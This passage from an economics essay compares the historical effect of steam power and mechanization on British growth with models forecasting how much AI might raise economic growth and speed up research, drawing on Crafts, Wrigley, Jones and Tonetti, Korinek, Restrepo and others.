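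Engineers in Cornwall had built high-pressure engines decades earlier, because they had to pump out tin mines in a county where coal was expensive. By the early 1830s, their improvements were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year. Mill owners in Lancashire had cheap coal and needed steady power, so for them the Cornish design was not worth its extra cost. An invention that worked well in one place could therefore do little for the country as a whole.

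The industries that changed most were also a small part of the economy. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13.4% of British workers in 1851. Farming and most services had changed much less. In 1870, mining and cotton still used almost half of all steam power.

The horsepower figures also fit poorly with the idea that engines replaced muscle. A mill owner choosing a steam engine in 1800 was often choosing it over a water wheel, and in those cases water had already replaced muscle.

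### Machines that did not need steam

Mechanization includes more than steam. In 1769, the year Watt patented his engine, Richard Arkwright patented a cotton-spinning machine that became known as the water frame because water drove it. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann found that inventors developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other forms of power before anyone ran them on steam. Crafts's steam figures therefore leave out much of what machines contributed to growth.

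The earlier *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) gives a broader measure, estimating the contribution of six industries that changed a great deal between 1780 and 1860: cotton, wool, iron, canals, shipping and railways. Output per worker grew 0.78% a year, and these industries together contributed 0.46 percentage points of that. The later estimates put steam's average contribution over the same period at about 0.11 points a year, roughly a quarter as much.

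Not all of the 0.46 came from replacing muscle. A canal lets one horse pull a much heavier load, and better ways of making iron saved fuel as well as labour. But the 0.46 is a fairer estimate of what mechanization contributed than the figure for steam alone, and it makes the premise that machines drove growth look much stronger. It is still small compared with the long-run growth of US income per person, which is 2% a year.

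American evidence also separates the effect of machines from the effect of the power that drove them. In 1899 the US Department of Labor published a study comparing the same production tasks done by hand and by machine. The economic historians Jeremy Atack, Robert Margo and Paul Rhode found that mechanized work took 85% less time, and attributed a third of the productivity gain directly to water and steam power. The other two thirds came from other changes, presumably including better tools and a finer division of labour. They also found that steam had a much larger effect than water, which suggests the two were not near equivalents.

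### Whether anything could have replaced steam

A social saving is small when the older technology could have done the same work for only slightly more money. Von Tunzelmann estimated that replacing every stationary steam engine in Britain in 1800 would have cost only 0.2% of national income. Bottomley objects in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (2024) that historians have undercounted the engines and have assumed, without good reason, that something else could always have done their work.

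The undercount comes from the government's factory returns, which left out whole industries and missed many factories they should have covered. Bottomley compiled a census of steam engines in Suffolk, a farming county, from sources including manufacturers' records, newspapers and trade directories. The official return for 1850 listed three engines there, but Bottomley found 66. For 1870, the census shows nearly three times as much steam power in use as the return does. Applying the Suffolk results to the whole United Kingdom gives 60% more steam power in 1870 than Kanefsky estimated, and at least twice as much in manufacturing.

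This correction changes Crafts's results less than one might expect. If stationary engines had 60% more power throughout, but grew at the same rate, they would have added about 0.19 percentage points a year to growth in 1850–70 instead of 0.12. Steam as a whole would have added 0.48, still well below computing's 0.68. The census also gives no reason to date steam's effect to the classic Industrial Revolution, because Suffolk had only 16 recorded engines as late as 1837. One rural county is weak evidence for a national figure, though Bottomley made cautious assumptions.

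The objection that water power could not always have replaced steam is more serious. London's main drainage system, finished in 1875, used four pumping stations with a combined 2,528 horsepower. A better-than-average water wheel produced about 40, so London would have needed more than sixty of them, on streams that probably had no suitable site for even one. Small towns could have the same problem. When Bury St Edmunds asked for advice on its water supply in 1858, it was told that the river did not fall far enough to raise water into the town. A steam engine of only about 8 horsepower solved the problem.

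In such cases there is no older technology to compare costs with. Much of the benefit also never appears in GDP. Life expectancy rose from 41 years in the 1840s to 50.5 in the 1900s, and one study that Bottomley cites attributes up to 60% of the fall in urban death rates between 1861 and 1900 to spending on sanitation. Bottomley doesn't estimate how much steam added to growth once these benefits are included, so this shows that Crafts's figures are incomplete, but not by how much.

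Crafts also left out spillovers, the productivity gains that steam brought to the rest of the economy but that earned nothing for the owners of steam engines. He thought they were negligible before 1850, because Birmingham and Manchester had already grown into industrial centres around canals. They may have been much larger later. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, delivered smoother power and encouraged bigger factories grouped closer together. Steamships made it cheaper for countries to specialize and trade.

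Transport is especially hard to value in this way, because some trade would not exist without it. A Russian ironworks that combined coal from the Donbas with ore from Krivoi Rog depended on a railway between the two. The historian Colin White called it nonsense to work out what carrying that coal by another route would have cost. A social saving measures how much less it cost to move goods, but leaves out the industries that grew up because the goods could move.

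The method can also overstate a technology's effect. If nobody had built railways, investors would have put their money into something else, which would also have raised output. Fogel therefore left out capital deepening. Doing the same with Crafts's figures cuts steam's contribution in 1850–70 from 0.41 points to 0.21. Crafts's figures describe how much growth came through steam, and he said that working out how much slower growth would have been without it is a much harder problem.

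Like a social saving, Acemoglu's estimate for AI multiplies the size of the affected activity by the fall in its cost. An economist who used that method in 1800 would have been about right on steam's contribution to growth over the next thirty years, but the calculation would have left out railways.

### Coal and the limits of land

Even a perfect account of yearly growth could leave out why steam mattered in the long run. The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that every economy before the Industrial Revolution depended on what plants could capture from sunlight each year. He explains in *The Path to Sustained Growth* that people and animals supplied most mechanical energy and got it from food and fodder, while heat came from wood. Food, fodder and wood all required land, so an economy could grow for a while by using land better, but eventually it would run short.

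Wrigley (2010), in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, focuses more on why the revolution did not soon end than on how it began, and his answer is coal. Leslie (2025) gives Wrigley's figures. Coal's share of the country's energy rose from 11% in the 1560s to 50% in 1700–09 and 79% in 1800–09. By 1800, getting as much energy from wood as from coal would have taken 11 million acres of woodland, about a third of the area of England.

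Coal supplied most of the country's energy when steam engines had only 35,000 horsepower, so people were mainly using it for heat, in homes and in trades such as brewing and brickmaking. It replaced firewood long before it replaced horses, which does not fit the story of engines replacing muscle. Wrigley's claim about muscle is that later, without engines to turn heat into motion, a shortage of mechanical energy would have held back output per worker.

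A rough calculation shows how tight that limit could have become. British steam engines had 9.7 million horsepower in 1907. If horses had replaced them, with one horse for each horsepower and three acres to feed each horse, they would have needed 29 million acres, about nine tenths of the area of England. Replacing steam's 35,000 horsepower in 1800 would have taken about 100,000 acres, which the country could easily have spared.

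Wrigley and Crafts can therefore both be right. Power was cheap enough in 1800 that more of it added little to output, but a shortage of it would have held the economy back as it grew. Growth accounting measures what an input adds at the time, so it can't detect a limit that the economy has not yet reached. The long-run argument shows that growth needed some way around the shortage of land, but Britain might have found ways other than coal, such as importing more food and fodder. The argument also doesn't explain why people kept finding better ways to use the coal.

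The economic historian Robert Allen argues that British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that used coal and capital to save labour, even when the same machines would have lost money elsewhere. The Cornish engine fits this reasoning well, since engineers worked hardest on saving coal where coal cost most. On Allen's account, expensive muscle helped bring about the Industrial Revolution by giving inventors a reason to replace it, though they still had to work out how.

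### Whether ideas came first

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, instead treats knowledge as central to growth. Earlier societies had produced important inventions, but progress usually slowed afterwards. In Mokyr's view, scientists, engineers and craftsmen in the eighteenth century increasingly tested what worked and shared it, helped by institutions that spread useful knowledge, so one invention led to others and innovation continued.

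Patents give this some support. A study that Crafts cites ranked British patents from 1702 to 1841 by how much attention later writers had paid to them. Half of the highest-ranked patents dated from before 1795, while half of all patents came after 1823. Many smaller improvements followed the famous early inventions, and TFP growth picked up after 1830. Crafts also estimates that technological change of all kinds accounted for 87% of the growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1860. That figure includes all TFP growth, and therefore measurement errors and better organization, but a good deal of it could still have come from ideas that had nothing to do with steam.

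The steam engine is mixed evidence on how much progress depended on theory. Engineers built useful engines long before physicists understood heat. But progress in mill engines stalled between 1800 and the 1830s, and high-pressure steam spread much faster after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it saved fuel. Better boilers, which depended on what metalworkers could make, also mattered.

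If Mokyr is right, the Industrial Revolution was partly a change in how people thought, and mechanized muscle was one result of that change. A technology that produces useful ideas would then act on the cause of the growth rather than on one of its effects. But someone who accepts this can't argue that mechanizing thought will raise growth because mechanizing muscle did. They have to argue directly that more thinking will speed up invention.

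The history is also a reason to be cautious about that argument. Britain lacked a good steam engine in 1800, but not because it lacked clever people. Cornish engineers had a better design within a few decades, and most industries could not use it until coal, boilers and users' needs had changed. More thinking might have shortened that delay, but it is hard to say by how much.

Tamay Besiroglu, who expects AI to bring explosive growth, draws a similar lesson. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that talk of an "intelligence explosion" was like "calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion". Physical power increased enormously, but he thought that changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and the move to cities, may have mattered about as much. He expects very capable AI to be one part of a similarly broad change.

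Crafts's figures support Besiroglu on the history. But the comparison with horsepower hides the fact that extra intelligence could help produce the other changes that growth needs, which extra horsepower could do only indirectly. AI might design a better plough or draft a law on company ownership, while a steam engine could do neither. People would still have to buy the plough and pass the law, so Besiroglu's point holds for changes that depend on many people acting, but less well for those that mainly need somebody to work out a design.

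### Free muscle in 1770

Jones and Tonetti used a formula for infinite automation to find that free and unlimited cognitive work would make today's economy 19% larger if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.3. The same formula can also test the comparison with mechanization, by estimating how much larger free and unlimited muscle would have made Britain's economy in 1770. The result is an illustration rather than a historical estimate, because the formula needs muscle's share of total costs, which nobody seems to have measured.

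Crafts puts labour's share of British income in 1770 at 61%. The share paid for human muscle must have been smaller, since weavers, clerks and shopkeepers were also paid for skill and attention. The table shows how many times larger the economy would have become, assuming either that half of labour's pay was for muscle, which is only a guess, or that all of it was.

| σ | Half of pay was for muscle | Half, and displaced workers take other jobs | All pay was for muscle |
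|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.84 | 2.56 |
| 0.75 | 2.98 | 3.96 | 16.9 |

Including draught animals would raise these figures. According to Visualizing Energy's *The price of power in the United Kingdom, 1300-2000*, they supplied most of Britain's power before the Industrial Revolution. *Possible Material Outcomes of Solar Power Revolution* (2021) puts their work at about 140 of the 200 kilowatt-hours of motive energy used per person each year before industrialization, with wind and water supplying the rest. These are amounts of energy, not costs, but if horses and their fodder took up another tenth of national income, the gain at σ = 0.3 would rise from 17% to 25%.

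The 17% is close to the 19% for cognitive work today mainly because both calculations assume that half of labour's pay went to the work in question, so the two figures are not independent evidence that cognitive work matters as much today as physical work did then.

Actual growth of 2% a year for 150 years made people almost twenty times richer, and no entry in the table reaches that. The closest one assumes that σ was 0.75 and that all wages paid for muscle. So either σ was much higher than Jones and Tonetti think, or most modern growth came from things the formula leaves out, such as new inventions, more capital and kinds of work that did not exist in 1770. The second explanation fits the history better, and it means that the 19% figure for AI is a poor guide to the long run. But the formula's failure to predict modern growth doesn't show that replacing muscle caused that growth, most of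 which took more than a century to arrive.

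## Can cheap thinking replace what stays scarce?

The weak-links argument depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If cognitive work is a third of the economy and becomes free and unlimited, output rises by 19% when σ is 0.3, by 50% when it is 0.5 and by 158% when it is 0.7. Economists have published estimates near all three values, though most of these estimates measure something slightly different from substitution between tasks.

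These estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour. In a meta-analysis of many earlier studies, Gechert and co-authors argue for an average elasticity of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval found values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Young found 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper bounds on σ, which is partly why they chose 0.3.

In a warehouse where people pack boxes and conveyor belts carry them, the firm can respond to higher wages in two ways. It can add belts so that packers spend less time waiting, which is substitution between the two tasks, or it can buy a packing machine, which moves a task from people to machines. A study's estimate of substitution between capital and labour includes both responses, because both increase machinery per worker. Only the first depends on σ, so σ can't be higher than that estimate.

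An upper bound of 0.5 is consistent with values as different as 0.3 and 0.1. These studies also compare the work of machines with the work of people, whereas the question about AI is how far thinking can make up for a shortage of physical work. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, which comes from Humlum's estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They add that other estimates, including one based on occupations, are above 1, which would mean there are no weak links. The evidence favours a value below 1, but it is much less clear how far below.

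### What happened to computers' income

The steep fall in computer prices provides a different kind of evidence. The share of US private business income that went to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing power has soared. Jones attributes this to weak links, meaning other inputs that computing could not easily replace. If it could have replaced them easily, firms would have bought so much more computing that its share of income would have risen.

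This is good evidence that σ is below 1 for computing, but not that it is as low as 0.3. When σ is constant, an input's income share changes in proportion to its relative price raised to the power 1−σ. Chip data in *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a commentary on a paper about AI and growth, imply that a dollar bought about 20 times as much microprocessor performance in 2013 as in 2000. If σ were 0.3 and there were no new uses for computers, their share would have fallen from its peak of 4.3% to about 0.5%. It fell only to 3.0%, which implies that σ is about 0.9.

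Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the gap. As computers got cheaper, they may also have taken over new tasks from people. Each new task would have brought in income, even if σ was 0.3. We can't tell which of the two explanations is right from the income share alone. But someone forecasting several decades ahead wants to include the new uses, so the higher figure is arguably the better guide.

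The size of the gain depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 0.9, the formula for infinite automation implies that free cognitive work would make the economy 38 times larger. Neither figure deserves much trust, because the formula is extremely sensitive when the elasticity is near 1. An elasticity of 0.85, for example, gives a tenfold gain. Still, the same facts about computers are compatible with either a gain of 19% or one larger than all of modern growth so far.

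Computers also left most of the job to people. A spreadsheet made an accountant faster, but the accountant still collected the salary. If a machine does the whole job, that income goes to the machine's owner instead, so the machine's share of income should rise for as long as it keeps taking over jobs. Capital's total share of US business income did rise, from 35% in 1950 to 42% in 2023, even though the computers' part of it shrank after 2000. The computer figures are therefore a poor guide to a machine that people are still putting to new uses, though they are a reasonable guide to a tool that has run out of them.

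### Very large changes in price

Economists estimate σ from past price changes, and it could be different for much larger ones. Suppose a builder pays $20 an hour for site work and $20 an hour for planning, and each section of a house takes an hour of each. A far more detailed plan would cut the site work to 12 minutes but take ten hours to draw up. The usual method costs $40 a section and the detailed one $204, so nobody uses the detailed one.

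If the price of planning falls by 90%, to $2 an hour, the usual method costs $22 and the detailed one $24, so the builder still doesn't switch. An economist who studied this firm over the whole period would conclude that planning can't replace site work and that σ is zero. But below about $1.78 an hour, the detailed method becomes cheaper, and the same site workers can build five times as many houses.

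Thompson and colleagues describe a more general version. In their example, tasks are imperfect substitutes, yet the economy can grow without limit by expanding any one of them while the rest stay fixed. This is possible because the value of a scarce task rises only up to a ceiling. When σ is constant, by contrast, that value keeps rising as everything else becomes more plentiful. The two cases can look the same in data from ordinary times.

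That is a weakness in forecasts that use one σ for changes of any size, but it doesn't show that cheap methods like the builder's are available and unused. For some work they probably are, because firms plan only as carefully as it pays them to. For other work, better planning doesn't help much. An old person who needs lifting out of bed still needs lifting however good the schedule is. Computing is the nearest thing to a test. Firms redesigned a great deal of work around it, and computing's share of income still fell.

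Buyers can also adapt by choosing things that need less of the scarce input. Somebody who finds restaurants too expensive can stay home and watch films. But rising incomes seem to push the other way. Thompson and colleagues point to evidence that as people get richer, they shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment. The first two use a lot of human time. Unless AI can do much of that work, or people come to accept a machine doing it, rising incomes will make human time a tighter constraint.

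### Objections to the slow forecast

Coey accepts that Jones and Tonetti's model is reasonable for measuring past automation, but objects that nothing in it is specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas raises productivity on every task, whereas Coey expects inventors to concentrate on the bottlenecks because that work will be the most profitable.

The incentive to improve non-cognitive work would get stronger. Today, a 1% improvement in the two thirds of the economy that is not cognitive work raises output by about 0.67%. If thinking were free and σ were below 1, the same improvement would raise output by the full 1%. But for decades inventors have had good reasons to save labour in building and care, and the historical automation rate already includes what they achieved. AI would have to make these inventors more successful than before, as well as better paid, to change the forecast.

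Coey also proposes treating AI systems as digital workers, a separate input that grows with investment in AI. They would directly relieve the shortage of human labour, but only on tasks that software can do. The calculation behind the 19% gain already assumes an unlimited supply of digital workers for cognitive work.

A more promising suggestion is that people and machines might do the bottleneck tasks together. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, so a better machine never makes a person faster at a task. Suppose an electrician spends two hours of an eight-hour day tracing faults on paper, looking up rules and writing quotes. If AI does all that, the electrician can do a third more wiring. If a quarter of the pay in all non-cognitive jobs is for this kind of thinking, cognitive work is five twelfths of GDP instead of a third. The gain at σ = 0.3 then rises from 19%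 to 26%, a worthwhile but modest correction.

Coey also suggests that AI might help research by making it easier to combine earlier discoveries and choose promising experiments, and that improvements in AI might speed up further improvements. Either effect could raise growth even if σ is as low as Jones and Tonetti think.

One can also accept a low σ and deny that it matters much. If machines can do unlimited amounts of half the remaining human tasks and the displaced workers move to the other half, output doubles even if σ is zero, and rises 2.7-fold if σ is 0.3. Someone who expects general-purpose robots within a few years can therefore expect very fast growth without disputing any of the estimates. Energy and materials, rather than labour, might then limit output, and σ would matter again because it would affect how well the economy could manage with less of them.

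### Work that growth can do without

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), the paper that Thompson and colleagues were discussing, asks which kinds of work would hold back growth in the long run. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning that computers could do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing. That amount differs from task to task, and for physical work it also counts the energy needed to run machines. The paper also assumes that the supply of computing grows without limit.

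Restrepo, an economist at Yale, divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can keep growing only if the amount of that work keeps growing or its marginal value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food, delivering goods and advancing science. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its marginal value stays below some ceiling. As examples, he suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

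The term "bottleneck" here covers more than weak links. If σ is constant, every task is a bottleneck, even when σ is above 1, because a task in fixed supply becomes more and more valuable as everything else grows. With AGI, the amount of computing needed to do a task is always finite, so computers eventually take over all the bottlenecks. Automating one becomes worthwhile once an extra hour of the work is worth more than the computing needed to produce it. Supplementary work may never become valuable enough to justify the computing, so people may keep doing it.

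Once computers do some of every kind of bottleneck work, people and computers simply add to each other. Leaving out supplementary work, output is

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the amount of computing, H is the amount of computing it would take to replace all human workers, and A converts computing into output. Suppose there are 1,000 workers and it takes 100 units of computing to replace each one, so H is 100,000. When computers also supply 100,000 units, people earn half of all income. Doubling the computing raises output by half and cuts people's share to a third, while wages stay the same. At 9.9 million units, people earn 1%, and from then on output grows almost exactly as fast as computing.

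The long-run growth rate no longer depends on the elasticity σ. But σ still affects how long the economy takes to reach that rate, and nearly all of the dispute about AI is over the next few decades. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as suggesting that growth may not need much of the work people do today, and that machines may never take it over. This is limited comfort for the workers who do this supplementary work, because machines would replace them unless they earned less than the cost of the computing needed to do their jobs.

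Thompson and colleagues question whether computing and labour are the only inputs that matter. Some minerals, for example, may stay scarce however much computing there is, and Restrepo's result holds only if AI can find ways around such shortages too. They also doubt that computing will keep growing fast enough, because chips have been improving more slowly and many tasks might long cost far more to do with AI than with people.

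Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, works out an example in which physical work takes ten million times as much computing to automate as cognitive work. With computing growing by about 22% a year, computers can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. The first date means little because the example has only about half a million workers, but the 81-year delay between the two doesn't depend on the number of workers. If computing doubled every year instead, the delay would be 23 years.

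Growth during the delay depends on σ. Bara sets it at 1 and makes physical work half the economy, so output keeps growing at half the rate of computing, about 10% a year, while people still do all the physical work. If σ were one half, output would at most double before it stopped growing. The value of σ could therefore determine whether the same computers and workers produce several decades of rapid growth, and nobody has measured it at this scale.

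### Fast growth with a low σ

Korinek and colleagues also use a σ below 1, but growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 in one of their scenarios. Their model divides every task into many performances, such as the review of a single contract. Either a person or a machine does each one, and AI gradually takes them over. The elasticity of 0.5 applies between any two performances, even two reviews of similar contracts, one by a lawyer and one by AI. This assumption is strict, since many clients would be happy with either review.

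AI can affect only the work done in cognitive occupations, which make up 62% of employment. Nurses' aides, electricians, drivers and others in the remaining occupations work as before. Displaced cognitive workers look for jobs there, but finding one takes time. The three scenarios differ in how much work AI does, how much it helps, and how often it replaces a person instead of assisting one.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
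|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity in that work, compared with no AI | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI use that replaces a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
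| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The 30% in the extreme scenario is almost half of all cognitive work. The model starts from 1.4% in mid-2026, and its adoption curves imply about 17% at the start of 2029, so a large part of the change comes in the final year. Research contributes very little, since by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI. This is partly because physical tasks still hold research back and partly because new ideas take decades to have their full effect.

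Growth is fast because machines take over some work while people move to other work. In the extreme scenario, machines have taken over 27% of the work people used to do. If everyone found another job, each remaining human task would have 37% more workers. Investors also add machines quickly, both for the work AI has taken over and for the rest of the economy. TFP growth accounts for 7.3 percentage points of the 15.4% growth. Additional capital accounts for the rest and also offsets a fall in employment.

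A low σ limits GDP most when output grows quickly in some tasks and barely at all in others. It has little effect in this scenario because former office workers and new capital move to the tasks that would otherwise lag. Solving the model's equations for an economy in which all displaced workers have found other jobs gives a GDP gain by 2030 of 43% with σ at 0.5, 42% at 0.3 and 40% at 0.1. The published figure of 32% is lower mainly because many workers are still looking for jobs or haven't changed occupation. Unemployment reaches 11.9%, while pay in the occupations that AI doesn't affect is 34% higher than it would have been without AI.

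### How much capital the extreme scenario needs

The supply of capital matters far more than σ. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the rent its owners can charge, and they also test other values.

| Rise in capital for a 1% rise in its rental price | GDP in extreme scenario, compared with no AI | Average wage, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
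| 3% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% |

With a tighter supply of capital, the gain falls by about a third. The average worker ends up worse off than without AI, because machines have taken over the work but there are too few of them to make everyone else much more productive.

Even the tightest of these cases needs a lot of investment. In the model, the capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP before AI arrives, so making it 56% larger costs almost two years of GDP. Between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, the extra investment would average more than half of what annual GDP would have been without AI. When capital responds by only 1%, the extra investment is still about a third of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones and Tonetti assume that total investment is 20% of GDP.

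Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their value of 3% is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend it by noting that AI mostly needs computing capacity, which companies can build in a year or two with money from around the world. This partly answers the problem, but the United States would have to attract a very large share of the world's savings. A test that limited added capital to what the country managed in past booms would have been more informative.

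### Two forecasts that share an author

Charles Jones is an author of both this model and the one in which growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075. The two forecasts are mostly compatible because they assume different rates of automation. Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast assumes that automation continues to follow its historical pattern, in which machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in private business each year. In the extreme scenario, machines take over roughly 14% of the remaining human work in 2029 alone, more than three times the rate that Jones and Tonetti found in the computer industry.

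In the newer model, Korinek and colleagues assume that automation goes that fast, without explaining why, to see what would follow. They attach no probability to any of the scenarios. Anthropic's website *What will our economic future look like?* lets visitors enter their own expectations and see what economy they imply. With modest inputs, growth in 2030 is 2.4%, not far from Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast.

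Korinek and colleagues also let the amount of capital and the number of people in other work change, while the 19% estimate holds both fixed. The two sets of results therefore differ mostly because of how quickly automation spreads and how freely workers and capital can move. The choice of σ, 0.3 in one and 0.5 in the other, explains very little of the difference.

The extreme scenario can't continue for long, though, because it includes no advances in robotics and people still do all the work in the other occupations. This is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. If AI went on to do all cognitive work without getting any better at each task, every displaced worker found another job, and capital were unlimited, the model's equations imply that GDP would end up about 4.1 times as large as without AI. Reaching that level would take roughly ten years of growth at the 2030 rate, and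 growth would then fall back towards 2% a year.

By that stage σ matters again. If it is 0.3 instead of 0.5, GDP ends up at 3.3 times its starting level. Even if AI then did its work for free, GDP would reach only 7.1 times its starting level with a σ of 0.5 and 4.0 times with a σ of 0.3, because the whole workforce would already be in jobs that AI can't do.

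## Can research advance on thinking alone?

Inventions can raise output even in work that AI can't take over. A better drill, for example, makes an electrician faster. The 19% estimate for free cognitive work leaves out such inventions. If research required only thought, cheap cognitive work could produce new technology almost without limit. But research also needs experiments, and each improvement tends to take more effort than the one before.

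### How fast ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady rate. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Each doubling had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A range of other industries, products and firms showed the same general pattern.

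Twenty doublings, over about forty years, made chips roughly a million times as dense. If research effort rose 18-fold over that time, each doubling needed about 16% more researchers than the last. We can use the idea production function to estimate φ from this, where φ describes how existing technology affects further progress. For progress to stay steady, 18^λ has to equal 1,000,000^(1−φ). If λ is 1, so that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, φ is about 0.79. If λ is one half, because researchers duplicate one another's work, φ is about 0.90. We can't tell which is right from the chip figures alone, but λ/(1−φ) is about 4.8 in both cases.

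That makes chips a very good field for research, despite the 18-fold rise. The table compares chips with the whole US economy and with three kinds of software. Tadepalli collected the software estimates.

| Technology | λ/(1−φ) | Research effort needed to keep the same pace after each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| US economy (TFP) | 0.32 | 8.7 times as much |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 2.3 times |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 1.7 times |
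| Language models | 1.89 | 1.4 times |
| Chip density | 4.8 | 1.16 times |

If the estimate is above 1, AI researchers on a fixed stock of computers could in principle keep speeding up their own progress. The software estimates are too rough to settle whether they could, ranging from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and from 0.53 to 1.12 for chess. The estimate for chips is far above 1, but a denser chip design adds no AI researchers until a factory has made the chips. The rows also measure different things. Doubling TFP would double what the whole economy produces from the same inputs, but none of the twenty doublings of chip density did that.

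Bloom and colleagues measure research effort as spending divided by a skilled worker's wage. This figure can rise because each improvement takes more thought, or because it takes more expensive equipment and tests. Cheap thinking would help a great deal in the first case and much less in the second, but the totals don't separate the two.

AI may also change λ. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. Natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. Scientists who take up AI may have been more productive to begin with, so AI probably doesn't account for the whole difference. But if researchers with similar tools concentrate on the same topics, they will duplicate more of one another's work, and extra research effort will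 produce less progress.

### When only the thinking is free

Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to reach patients: two years to choose a target and design a molecule, two years of laboratory and animal tests, seven years of trials in people, and one year of review by a regulator. These are round numbers for illustration. If AI did the design work instantly, the drug would arrive after ten years. If simulations also replaced the laboratory and animal tests, it would arrive after eight. Smarter AI could not shorten the trials just by thinking faster, because a trial that measures how patients are doing after five years has to follow them for that long.

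Long trials delay new drugs but don't limit how many can be developed, because a company with enough money and volunteers could run a hundred trials at once. Long trials do limit how many generations of drugs can each build on the trial results of the last. A century has room for about eight such generations if each takes twelve years, or about twelve if each takes eight.

Better thinking can also improve the choice of what to test. If one in ten drugs entering trials worked, and better predictions raised that to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. That could easily matter more than the years saved on design. Bazzichi and colleagues review studies that find AI speeds up drug discovery, the search that comes before trials. But the effect is strongest for drugs of medium novelty, and at firms whose experts know enough to weed out false leads. This suggests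 that AI's predictions are least helpful for the most original drugs.

Some of the delay comes from official procedure rather than biology or a shortage of ideas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19. A key US meeting on whether to authorize it took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. More intelligence in the laboratory would not shorten that notice period, though a government could change the rule in an emergency.

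Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out how such bottlenecks affect the pace of research. (Charles Jones, who developed the weak-links forecasts, is a different economist.) Benjamin Jones treats research as a set of tasks with a fixed budget. About two thirds of research spending goes on people, and the rest on machines, buildings and materials. He mostly uses the equivalent of an elasticity of substitution, σ, of one half between tasks.

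If everything in that last third became infinitely productive, research would advance 2.25 times as fast. It would speed up by a factor of 1.5 because those tasks would no longer hold it back, and by another factor of 1.5 because the laboratory could spend the money it saved on its other tasks. But AI is only one kind of research machine. If it does half of the non-human work, and microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators stay as they are, research would advance only 1.44 times as fast.

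AI can do much more by taking over what researchers do. Jones's formula implies that if thinking becomes free, and a share p of the budget pays for things that thinking can't replace, research speeds up by a factor of (1/p)^(1/(1−σ)).

| Share of budget thinking can't replace | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 20% | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 2% | 50 | 270 | 2,500 |

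A drug company that spends most of its money on trials belongs near the top of the table, and a mathematics department near the bottom. Fields differ far more than the estimates of σ do, which is why Jones thinks the share of research tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. With σ at one half, he finds that research can't become ten times faster until AI takes over about half of human researchers' tasks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If more than half of researchers' tasks have to happen outside a computer, no number of those geniuses could make research ten times faster.

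These figures apply to a single laboratory that can buy more of everything else at today's prices. If all drug companies tried to double their number of trials at the same time, they would have to compete for the same doctors and volunteers, and the gain would be smaller.

Jones's evidence for σ is indirect. It comes from his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of fields of science and invention, which examined how far a strong researcher makes up for a weak colleague. That may not tell us much about how far thinking makes up for missing experiments. Jones also points out that a large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence that faster calculation alone was not enough. But much of what still held economists back was other kinds of thinking, such as choosing a question and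 interpreting the answer, which AI may also be able to do.

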